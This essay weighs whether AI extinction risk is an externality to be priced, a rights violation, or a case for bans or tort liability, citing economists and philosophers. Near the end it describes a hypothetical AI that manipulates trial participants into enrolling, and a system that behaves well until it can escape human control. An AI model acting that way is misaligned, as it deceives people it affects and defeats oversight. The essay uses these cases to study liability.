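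Maheshwari and Nyholm explain the wrong as domination, meaning one party's unchecked power to decide how safe another will be. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. If they are right, an AI firm might remove much of the wrong by submitting to a public body that could stop it, even if some individuals still objected. The domination explanation therefore fits Häggström's proposal for democratic consent better than an individual right of refusal does.

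### When a risky act may be forbidden

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary around them. He asks whether others are forbidden to cross it without consent, or may cross it if they compensate the person afterwards. He uses "forbid" to mean punishing offenders as well as making them pay compensation.

Nozick gives several reasons why compensation is not always enough. One is that compensating people only for their loss leaves all the gains to the person who crossed the boundary. Suppose that crossing my boundary is worth $100 to you and that I would have accepted $60 to allow it. If you had asked, we might have settled on $80. If you cross first and then compensate me for exactly what I lost, I get $60 and you keep the whole $40 surplus.

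Another reason is fear. Someone who thinks a neighbour was lucky to collect $2,000 for a broken arm would still be afraid if a stranger announced that he might break their arm next month and would pay them $2,000 if he did. People whose arms he never broke would get no compensation for their fear. Nozick adds that money may not be able to make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes the harm may be unable to pay.

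Nozick also rejects the opposite rule, that nobody may cross a boundary without prior consent. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or finding and asking everyone would cost more than the act is worth. He admits he has no precise principle for deciding which of these acts to allow.

He lists three possible rules for acts that only risk a crossing. Society can forbid the act, allow it if the actor compensates the people it actually harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed. Victims can't be compensated after extinction. Compensating everyone beforehand is possible in principle, but the firm in the running example could not afford it at a 1% risk.

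Two of Nozick's examples suggest how he might treat an AI firm. He thinks a society that bans someone with epilepsy from driving should compensate that person, because nearly everyone else drives and the ban puts them at a serious disadvantage. But suppose a manufacturer wants to use a very risky process that is efficient and, if all goes well, harmless. Nozick says the residents near the factory would "surely not" have to compensate the manufacturer for stopping it. Training a frontier AI model looks much more like the factory's process than like driving a car. The people exposed could then insist on more testing without paying for it, whereas under the Coasean approach one way to get the testing done was for them to pay the firm.

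Nozick accepts pricing for some harms. He would allow ordinary pollution if its benefits exceed its costs, and thinks the people who benefit should actually compensate those who suffer. This is stricter than the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that they could.

### Consent, damages or a ban

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe three ways the law can protect an entitlement, such as a household's right to clean air. Under a property rule, a factory that wants to pollute has to buy the household's permission, and the household can refuse any offer. Under a liability rule, the factory can pollute without permission if it pays a sum set by a court or other public body. Under an inalienability rule, the household may not sell the right.

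A Pigouvian charge is closest to a liability rule. The factory can use up the clean air if it pays what officials think the damage is worth, even if the neighbours would have demanded more. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a tax of this kind on sales of land to polluters, equal to the estimated harm to the neighbours. The main difference from a liability rule is that the money goes to the treasury instead of the victim.

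The rights view implies something more like a property rule over each person's life. Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law doesn't apply one to accidents. Drivers would have to negotiate with everyone they might injure and buy the right to injure them in advance, which would stop many worthwhile activities.

Even a small number of vetoes can block a good bargain. In their example, a town wants to build a park on land divided among 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The park is worth $10 million to the town, so it could pay every owner in full and have $2 million left over. But each owner has a reason to hold out for part of the $2 million, and if enough of them do, the park won't be built. For the same reason, an AI firm that needed permission from 8.2 billion people would have no chance of getting it.

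Calabresi and Melamed see this as a reason to let a public body set the price. The argument is more convincing for land than for lives, because an owner who values a plot at $8,000 and demands $12,000 is bargaining, while a person who refuses to gamble with their children's lives might not accept any amount of money.

Economic reasoning can also lead to a ban. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if a charge would be so high that nobody would pay it, the state might as well prohibit the activity and save the effort of calculating the charge. At a 2% risk, the firm in the running example would owe $164 trillion for a model worth $100 trillion, so a ban would have the same result as the charge. Calabresi and Melamed also favour prohibition when a harm to third parties is serious and officials can't measure it objectively enough. They explain nearly all of these choices by efficiency and the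 distribution of wealth, though they concede that this explanation does not seem wholly satisfactory.

### Whether a right against risk would forbid driving

If people have a right that nobody expose them to a risk of death, it seems that nobody may drive through their town or fly a plane over their house. Rights theorists have struggled with this objection for decades. Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that requiring everyone's actual consent would let each person veto other people's driving or coal fires, resulting in "a society of stalemates".

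One reply is that the right applies only when the probability of harm exceeds some threshold, but it is hard to set that threshold without choosing an arbitrary number. Nozick considers a limit based on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But in his tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the value of a statistical life is $1 million, a one-in-100-million chance of death has the same expected cost as losing a penny. The limit would therefore have to be at least that strict, which would probably rule out a lot of ordinary driving.

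In practice, regulators and experts use thresholds. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and few go above one in 10,000. Someone who thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is below one in 10,000 can use this reply, but developers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more can't, because 10% is a thousand times higher.

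The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for his own, but puts the current risk in double digits and the acceptable level far below that. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

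A limit on each person's risk also doesn't account for the importance of humanity's survival. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives each person the same risk as a product that is certain to kill about 8,000 people chosen at random. Many people would consider the first much worse because it could end humanity, but this is hard to explain if only each individual's claim matters.

Another reply relies on reciprocity. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to impose normal risks of death on one another, because each would gain the freedom to drive in exchange for accepting the risk from other drivers. Nozick objects that a child killed by a car never gets the benefit. The argument is still a plausible defence of imposing the risks of driving on adults, but it is much weaker for AI, because a handful of firms impose the risk on billions of people who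 have no comparable risk to impose in return.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to protect both the freedom of the person acting and the safety of everyone else. Steigleder argues that people may generally take a risk if, with proper precautions, harm doesn't normally follow, and if any harm would be moderate and temporary or almost fully compensable. Steigleder would relax the first condition for someone with a bad cold, who may well infect a colleague but doesn't always have to stay at home, because isolation would burden them more than a cold is likely to burden the colleague. Extinction is not moderate, temporary or compensable, so a firm building dangerous AI would need some other justification.

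The most promising justification for imposing a risk is shared benefit, the idea that a person can't complain about a risk if it belongs to a fair system that leaves them better off overall. Hansson uses the example of a polluting factory in Sweden to explain why the total benefit isn't enough. The country may gain more than it loses, while the people who live next to the factory bear all the danger and receive little of the money.

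AI could meet this standard more easily than the factory could, since a model that cured diseases might help almost everyone. In the running example, a person who gained $11,000 from the model would come out ahead at a 1% risk, while a person who gained $2,000 would not. At 0.1%, the risk costs each person $1,000, so both would come out ahead. Aaronson defends the 2% figure in a similar way, arguing that humanity faces other serious threats even without advanced AI and that AI might save it from them. If AI removed more danger than it added, even people who cared only about survival would have a reason to welcome it.

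The reply is therefore strong if the risk is small and nearly everyone benefits, but both conditions are disputed. It also leaves open who gets to decide that the gamble is worthwhile. A surgeon, for example, needs a patient's consent even if the operation would help.

### Who is harming whom

The rights view conflicts with Coase's claim that harm is reciprocal, which treats the firm and the people it endangers alike. Steigleder accepts that both parties often contribute to a risk, if only because the person at risk is in a particular place. But often that person has every right to be there, while the other party creates the danger by choosing to act. Only the actor can decide whether the act happens. For Steigleder, this difference in power means that the actor has to justify imposing the risk, and the person at risk doesn't have to justify being safe.

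Coase's argument works well for the doctor and the confectioner because either could have moved, so it made sense to ask who could do so more cheaply. It works less well for the people an AI firm endangers, because they contribute to the conflict only by being alive.

Stopping the firm also does harm, as Coase would insist. If the model would have led to a cure for cancer, some patients will die because of the ban. Many rights theorists would answer that everyone has a right not to be killed by the firm, while the patients have no comparable right to have the firm build the model. This will not convince readers who doubt that killing is worse than failing to save. Coase's approach avoids the distinction by comparing the harms directly. The comparison may well favour the people at risk, but their protection then depends on its result.

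### An act can be both

Nothing in the definition of an externality prevents the same act from also being a wrong. The lack of agreement that helps to make an effect external is exactly what the rights view objects to. But the two can also come apart:

| Case | Is there an externality? | Is it a wrong on the rights view? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm imposes a 1% risk of extinction and pays nothing | Yes | Yes |
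| A firm imposes a 0.1% risk without asking and pays the full charge | No, the firm has internalised the cost | Yes, unless one of the replies above applies |
| A firm imposes a risk that everyone exposed has freely accepted | No | No |
| A careful driver passes a pedestrian and pays nothing for the tiny risk | Yes | No |

Economists can therefore call AI risk an externality without denying that it is also a wrong. They are mistaken only if they add that a firm owes nothing more once it has paid the charge. Rights theorists are mistaken if they deny that there is any external cost, because the firm's lack of a financial reason to run more tests is a problem on either view.

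In the running example, the two views often lead to the same recommendation. At a 1% or 2% risk, a firm that faced the full charge would stop, and a rights theorist would say it should. The disagreement is clearest at 0.1%, where the charge is $8.2 trillion and the firm expects to earn about $10 trillion, so it pays the charge and builds. If a government concluded that the firm had no right to impose even this risk, that charge would be too low, and the government would need a ban or a penalty of more than $10 trillion.

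## Whether a price can be set on a harm this large

Every charge in the running example has been the chance of extinction times $8,200 trillion, which values each life at $1 million. A textbook Pigouvian charge works slightly differently, and $1 million a life may be the wrong value for large risks.

### Charging for a single launch

A textbook charge equals marginal damage, the harm from one more unit of output. In the earlier factory example, every unit did the same 10 of damage, so a charge of 10 a unit also added up to the total damage. That stops being true when each unit does more damage than the last. Suppose the factory still sells at 40 and its next unit still costs 10 + *q*, but that unit does *q* of damage. The best output is 15, where 10 + 2*q* = 40, and a charge of 15 a unit leads the factory to produce that amount. The factory then pays 225, although it does only 112.5 of damage.

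The overpayment doesn't change how much an open factory should produce, but it can change whether the owner opens the factory at all. At an output of 15, the factory earns 337.5 before the charge. If opening it costs a fixed 150, its net value to everyone together is 337.5 − 150 − 112.5 = 75. But a charge of 225 would leave the owner with a loss of 37.5, so the owner would not open it. For an all-or-nothing decision, the right charge is the total damage of 112.5, which leaves the owner with the net value of 75.

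A firm either launches an AI model or doesn't, so the charge has to equal the whole expected external harm, which is the probability of the catastrophe times everything people outside the firm would lose.

At a 0.001% risk, the charge is $82 billion, or $10 for each person alive. A firm that expects to earn $10 trillion will pay it and launch. It will also take more care, since testing that halved the risk would save it $41 billion. A price is supposed to have both effects. At a 1% risk, the charge is $82 trillion, far more than any company is worth, so it acts as a ban.

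Unlike an ordinary ban, the charge shrinks if the firm makes its model safer, and the firm could go ahead once the risk fell below about 0.12%. Oddly, a firm expecting $20 trillion could go ahead with a risk of up to 0.24%, so more profitable firms may impose more risk.

### Benefits that nobody pays the firm for

At a 1% risk, the charge stops the firm from launching the model, even though the launch passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the firm collects only $10 trillion of the model's $100 trillion value.

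Some of the missing $90 trillion goes to people who never deal with the firm, such as patients who take a drug that another company discovered with the model. Their gain is an external benefit, just as smoke is an external cost. The rest goes to customers who would have paid more than the firm charged. A price covers their purchases, so economists wouldn't call their gain an externality. But it still matters when the firm decides whether to launch at all, because the firm has to cover the $82 trillion from its revenue, which doesn't include what customers gain beyond the price.

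The textbook fix is a subsidy. With a 99% chance that the launch goes well, the expected benefit to others is about $89 trillion. If the government paid the firm that amount and charged it $82 trillion, the firm would receive a net $7 trillion for taking a 1% chance of killing everyone. This follows from the Kaldor–Hicks test, but I doubt any government would do it.

In practice, the forecast of benefits would come largely from the firm, which has a strong incentive to inflate it. Paying the firm only once the benefits arrive would help, but someone would have to lend it $82 trillion in the meantime. Officials who knew enough to set both payments could instead compare the two totals and allow or refuse the launch.

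### What economists get when they value the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Paying that much can be reasonable because the person stands to lose all their remaining years.

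Jones then takes it as given that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. Safety spending lowers the probability, with diminishing returns, and some of the risk is impossible to remove. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives:

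*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Multiplying that by a 1% risk and a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 gives 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would be worthwhile.

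In the full baseline, half of the 1% risk is removable, and spending one entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The results move a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Best safety spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

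Even the baseline spending leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures includes the value of future generations.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of safety research. Nobody knows how much risk a year's GDP of research would remove, and Jones lets the answer range from none of the removable risk to 99% of it. The value placed on a life is also American. If everyone on Earth were valued at $10 million, the charge for a 1% risk would be $820 trillion instead of $82 trillion. Jones says that AI labs' actions clearly have huge externalities and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research,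 but doesn't propose a charge.

Growiec and Prettner, whose planner tolerated a 0.28% chance of extinction earlier, ask how much risk is worth taking for much faster growth. Their answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, a number economists write as *θ*. At *θ* = 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the previous one. Above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before, and no amount of wealth can push a person's wellbeing past a certain level. If AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the results are:

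| *θ* | Highest chance of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of *θ* above 1, which fit most evidence on how individuals treat risk. Even at *θ* = 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction.

I wouldn't put much weight on the bottom row, because it also depends on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The published figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount, so they are already nearly as well off as anyone can be and AI could barely improve their lives. The figures also imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption. Jones's $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, makes a year of life worth about four and a half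 years' consumption. Using that number in the same calculation, still with *θ* = 2, raises the limit from 0.001% to about 10%. The lower valuation at least resembles what people pay for safety, while the higher one implies that people would hardly ever accept the risk of getting into a car.

A charge based on what people would pay to reduce the risk could also fall as the danger grew. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so reduces their incentive to invest in avoiding it. Someone who expects the world to end within ten years has little reason to fund a safety programme that would take twenty years to work.

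### The most risk that money can buy

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as those that workers accept for slightly higher pay. Extinction is a non-marginal harm, meaning one large enough to change the prices, wealth or population that economists use to value it. Even for a single person, multiplying the value of a statistical life by the probability of death doesn't work once that probability is large.

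Suppose a person with wealth *w* faces no other risk of death. Their utility, a measure of how good their life is for them, is *u*(*w*) if they live and 0 if they die. More wealth raises utility, but never above some ceiling *ū*. A firm offers them a payment *m* to accept a probability *p* of death. They should agree only if

(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* + *m*) ≥ *u*(*w*)

*u*(*w* + *m*) stays below *ū* however large *m* is, so no payment is enough once *p* reaches 1 − *u*(*w*)/*ū*. If the person already has 90% of the greatest utility that money could give them, they won't accept a 10% risk of death for any sum. The money is useless to them if they die, and if they live it can't improve their life enough to make up for the risk.

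This is a limit on willingness to accept, the least a person would take to bear a harm. Willingness to pay, the most they would give to avoid it, behaves quite differently because nobody can pay more than they have. The next table uses *θ* = 2 and a person with lifetime wealth of about $111,000, which gives the running example's $1 million value of a statistical life and puts the person at 90% of the ceiling:

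| Risk of death | $1 million × risk | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $991 | $1,010 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $9,200 | $11,100 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $16,900 | $25,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $34,500 | $100,000 |
| 9% | $90,000 | $49,700 | $900,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $52,600 | No sum is enough |

The multiplication is roughly right when the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Paying everyone the least they would accept would cost $91 trillion instead of $82 trillion, which is still less than the model is worth. At 5%, the multiplication gives half the correct amount, and at 10% it gives a finite price even though nobody would accept the risk for any amount of money. Several of the AI developers quoted earlier put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

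The 10% ceiling is only an example. With *θ* = 2, the ceiling depends on the ratio of a person's value of a statistical life to their lifetime wealth. In the table, that ratio is nine, so the ceiling is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Jones's figures give a ratio of about 4.5 and a ceiling of about 18%. If *θ* is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and enough money could in theory compensate a person for any risk short of certain death.

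*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a work on computer-aided medical diagnosis, uses a model of this kind, in which the price of a small risk is proportional to its size, but no amount of money will persuade a person to accept a probability of death above some maximum. It also reports what an expert said he would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. His answers stayed within a factor of two of proportionality, with a median value of $20 million a life. This gives some support for using the multiplication for risks of a few per cent, though it is only one person's answers to hypothetical questions about his own death.

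Not everyone accepts that the price per unit of risk should rise. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) is a law article about whether a court could stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth. It discusses the suggestion that people might demand infinite money to face a one-in-two chance of death, and answers that a life doesn't change in value with the probability of losing it, so such demands only show that people value risk irrationally. I think this is wrong. The person in the table values their life the same in every row and makes no mistakes. They ask for more per unit of risk because each extra dollar does them less good and because they are less likely to be alive to spend it.

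The choice between the two measures can therefore decide whether a launch passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. If the firm needs people's agreement, a launch above the risk ceiling fails however valuable the model is. If people instead have to pay for their safety, their total offer can't exceed the world's wealth, so a valuable enough model passes at any risk.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

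The calculations so far assume that the probability is known. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that when it is unknown, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail completely. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

Weitzman asks how much a person today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The poorer people turn out to be then, the more the extra unit is worth. With *θ* = 2, it is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. The total depends on whether the probability of each disaster falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises. Here are two invented cases:

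| Future consumption | Value of an extra unit | Probability (thin tail) | Adds to the total | Probability (fat tail) | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

If the probability of a disaster falls much faster than its harm grows (a thin tail), worse disasters soon add almost nothing to the expected harm. When the probability falls more slowly than the harm grows (a fat tail), each worse disaster adds more than the last, and the expected harm grows without limit as worse disasters are included.

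Weitzman expects a fat tail because people have to learn how dangerous the world is from a limited number of observations. The tail could be thin if they knew exactly how widely outcomes vary, but they have to estimate that spread, and averaging over all its possible values, including some very large ones, fattens the tail. More data helps, but no finite amount solves the problem, because the disasters that dominate the sum are ones nobody has observed. In his climate example, Weitzman gives a doubling of greenhouse gases a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these numbers unbelievably crude and argues that their crudeness is a reason for more concern.

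The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove a minute chance of an asteroid impact, and nobody does. Robert Pindyck made the related point that any cap on the value of an extra unit makes the total finite, and a thin-tailed risk can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

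These replies seem right about the infinity. Weitzman himself had allowed that some very large number limits the loss, perhaps "the value of statistical civilization". He later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). Still, the answer may depend mostly on where the analyst caps the loss, and there is little evidence to settle that.

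In the running example, if death has a utility of 0 and each life a value of $1 million, the loss from extinction can't exceed $8,200 trillion, excluding people not yet born. The expected loss is therefore finite whatever the probability. But Weitzman's concern returns in a milder form when advisers disagree. Suppose nine out of ten equally credible advisers put the risk at 0.001% and the tenth puts it at 10%. Their average is about 1%, so the charge is $82 trillion. Without the tenth adviser, it is $82 billion. One person's opinion raises the charge from a modest fee to an amount that works as a ban, and no experiment could safely show whether that person is right.

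### When further harm costs nothing extra

In 1972, the economist David Starrett pointed out a different problem, which arises when damage has a maximum. It affects the missing markets that Arrow imagined, such as one where a factory buys its neighbour's permission to pollute. Suppose the neighbour is a laundry that earns 500. Each unit of smoke costs it 20, so it closes after 25 units, and any further smoke does it no harm. If permission sells at any price above zero, the laundry does best by closing and selling unlimited permission. At a price of zero, it sells none, but the factory still wants some. No price makes supply equal demand, so the market has no equilibrium.

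Economists call damage of this shape nonconvex. Andreas Papandreou replied to Starrett that the problem comes from the institutions in the model rather than from the smoke. Nobody can physically emit an unlimited amount of smoke, so the law need not let the laundry sell unlimited permission to emit it. This seems a good reply to the claim that such a market is impossible.

The charge is still not easy to set. Suppose the factory again sells at 40, has costs of 10 + *q* for the next unit, and already produces 30 units, so the laundry has closed. An official who measures the damage from the thirtieth unit will find none and set a charge of zero. The factory earns 450 and the laundry nothing. At an output of 10, the factory would earn 250 and the laundry 300, which is 100 more in total. The official can discover this only by comparing the combined earnings at the two outputs.

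The damage is limited in the same way because each person can die only once. If the world is otherwise safe, a launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and the charge is $82 trillion. If other firms have already created a 50% chance of extinction, the same launch adds half a percentage point, and the charge falls to $41 trillion. A firm would therefore pay less for endangering people if its rivals behaved more recklessly. The effect is trivial when the total risk is 1 or 2%, but not at the higher figures that some developers give.

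### Limits instead of prices

In 1974, Weitzman compared charges with limits on quantity for cases where officials don't know what it costs firms to cut back. Suppose a unit of pollution turns out to be worth 10 more to a factory than officials expected. Each further unit is worth 1 less to the factory than the one before, and does 4 more damage. Ideally, the factory would emit 2 more units than officials had planned. Under a charge, it emits 10 more units, which is 8 too many and wastes 160. Under a fixed limit, it emits no more, which is 2 too few and wastes 10. If the 1 and the 4 are swapped, the charge wastes less than 1 and the limit still wastes 10. So limits do better when damage rises more steeply than the firm's cost of cutting back, and charges do better in the opposite case.

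Each additional tenth of a percentage point in the probability of extinction adds the same $8.2 trillion in expected harm, at least for small risks. The marginal harm is therefore constant over that range, although people sometimes assume it rises steeply in a catastrophe. On Weitzman's reasoning, a charge would work well if officials could measure the probability.

Officials can't measure catastrophic risk, so they would have to charge for something else. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among AI's externalities but warns that measurement is a serious difficulty for AI taxes. Electricity is among the easier things to tax because utilities already meter it, but it is hard to tell which electricity was used for AI. The computing power used in training is another candidate. But the danger might be negligible up to some level of computing power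 and then rise abruptly, in which case a limit on computing power would be safer than a tax on it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason to prefer limits: developers and regulators disagree about the danger. In their model, a developer can first release a system to some of the population, learn from the results, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and regulators can't observe how optimistic.

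A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works if everyone holds the same beliefs about the risk, but it fails when the firm is more optimistic than the regulator, because the firm expects to pay less than the regulator intends. In the running example, a regulator who thinks the risk is 1% wants the firm to face an expected bill of $82 trillion. A firm that thinks the risk is 0.01% expects to pay only $820 billion, so it launches.

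Charging in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, removes most of that problem. But an optimistic developer still worries too little about the harm it would suffer itself and wants to test on too many people, because it expects good results. A tax could correct for both if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. A single tax rate therefore leads most developers to test too much or too little.

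Guerreiro and colleagues propose regulating in two stages instead. If the uncertainty is high, the regulator first caps the number of people on whom a developer may test the system. Every developer in the model wants to test on more people than the cap allows, so they all test on exactly that number, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues regard Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of the first stage.

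Their result does not show that taxes fail in general. They note that a tax schedule with sudden jumps, which took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient plan, would work just as well. They also assume that the developer can charge users the full value of the system, so the model leaves out benefits the developer isn't paid for. Harm in the model is proportional to the number of users, which suits fraud or misinformation but not a system that might escape human control during the test. Such a system could be as dangerous with a thousand users as with a billion.

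Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider a release that nobody can reverse. The two stages then become one decision, and the regulator should permit the launch only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. In the running example, that means permitting any model with a risk below about 1.2%. This avoids the charge's mistake of blocking a launch at 1%, and the regulator needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the threshold. But a firm with a permit at 1% still has no financial reason to do the extra testing that would halve the risk. The regulator would have to know about the testing and make it a condition of the permit.

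## Whether harm that cannot be insured or compensated can still be charged to firms

Charges and permits both apply before a launch, but the law more often lets a dangerous activity go ahead and makes whoever causes harm pay afterwards. Tort law, which covers most lawsuits over injuries that don't involve a contract, works this way. People who doubt that tort law could handle an AI catastrophe tend to conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that no insurer will cover the harm, that no firm could pay for it, and that no payment could reach the victims.

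| Harm | Will an insurer cover it? | Can a firm worth $1 trillion pay? | Can money reach the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot kills a pedestrian | Usually | Yes | No, only the family |
| An AI agent does $15 billion of damage, and the firm's policies exclude AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pathogen made with AI does $20 trillion of damage | No | About a twentieth of it | Only the survivors |
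| Human extinction | No | No | No |

A court can't compensate a pedestrian who has been killed, but it can still charge the driver for the death. The three claims also don't affect whether a harm is an externality, which depends on whether a price or an agreement covers it. If no insurer will price a risk and no court could collect for it, the firm has even less reason to take it into account.

### Charging a firm without paying the victims

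In the earlier factory example, output fell to the right level even though the charge went to the treasury, because the factory's decision depended on how much it had to pay, not on who received the money. A charge can therefore internalise a cost without compensating anyone.

Economists often prefer to charge a polluter without compensating the victims. If neighbours were paid for the smoke they put up with, some would stop drying their washing indoors, and other people might move in next door for the money. This reason doesn't apply to extinction, because people can't change their exposure to it by moving.

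Even a charge of the right size leaves a problem if the victims receive none of it. Suppose the firm in the running example is about to impose a 0.1% risk of extinction, and the United States collects the full charge of $8.2 trillion. The firm now has the right incentive, and the revenue comes to about $24,000 for each American. But 96% of the people exposed live elsewhere. They each bear a risk they value at $1,000 and receive none of the money, so they are subsidising the US budget.

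Sharing the money equally would fix the distribution, but a tax refund doesn't make the firm answer to each person in particular, or acknowledge that the firm owed them something, as damages do. On the view that endangering people wrongs them, a firm that pays the treasury hasn't settled with the people it wronged.

### When a firm has less to lose than it could destroy

The second claim is that no firm could pay, and this does weaken incentives. A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of doing $20 trillion of damage. Damage on that scale is plausible, since a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion. But the firm can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $1 billion.

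A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $10 billion to everyone else and $500 million to the firm. If it cost $5 billion, the firm would not take it. A precaution that cut the damage from $20 trillion to $2 trillion, without making a disaster less likely, would be worth $18 billion to everyone else and nothing to the firm, because the disaster would bankrupt it either way. Expected liability for extinction is zero, because nobody would be left to sue.

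Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms with little to lose take less care. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also discusses how the possibility of bankruptcy makes safety slightly cheaper, since a firm that went bankrupt would lose the money to victims anyway if it hadn't spent it on safety. But at a 0.1% risk of bankruptcy, the discount on $1 billion of precautions is only about $1 million.

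Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal to make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay. If five firms worth $1 trillion each shared the liability, their combined expected loss would be $5 billion instead of $1 billion, and each would have a reason to monitor the others. The proposal would still leave three quarters of the expected harm uncovered, and it does nothing about extinction.

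Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it wasn't. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, although several startups probably couldn't. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, and thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter more. That seems right for accidents of this size. But none of these companies could pay for $20 trillion of harm, so even a founder who wasn't overconfident would face only a small part of it.

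### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making firms pay before a catastrophe, when a dangerous system causes a smaller harm. They would owe punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, based on how much worse the harm could have been.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Under Weil's proposal, the patients could sue for both their injuries and the catastrophe that the developer risked.

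The firm in the earlier example, which is worth $1 trillion, causes $20 billion of expected harm. If we ignore the $1 billion it already expects to pay, damages for a near miss have to be large enough that it expects to pay $20 billion. If its system has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, the damages have to be $200 billion, which the firm can pay. If the chance is only 1%, they have to be $2 trillion, twice what the firm is worth.

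Weil accepts this limit and expresses it as a ratio. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest award a firm could pay. Our firm can pay $1 trillion, so with only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages would cover $10 trillion of damage, half of what the firm might cause.

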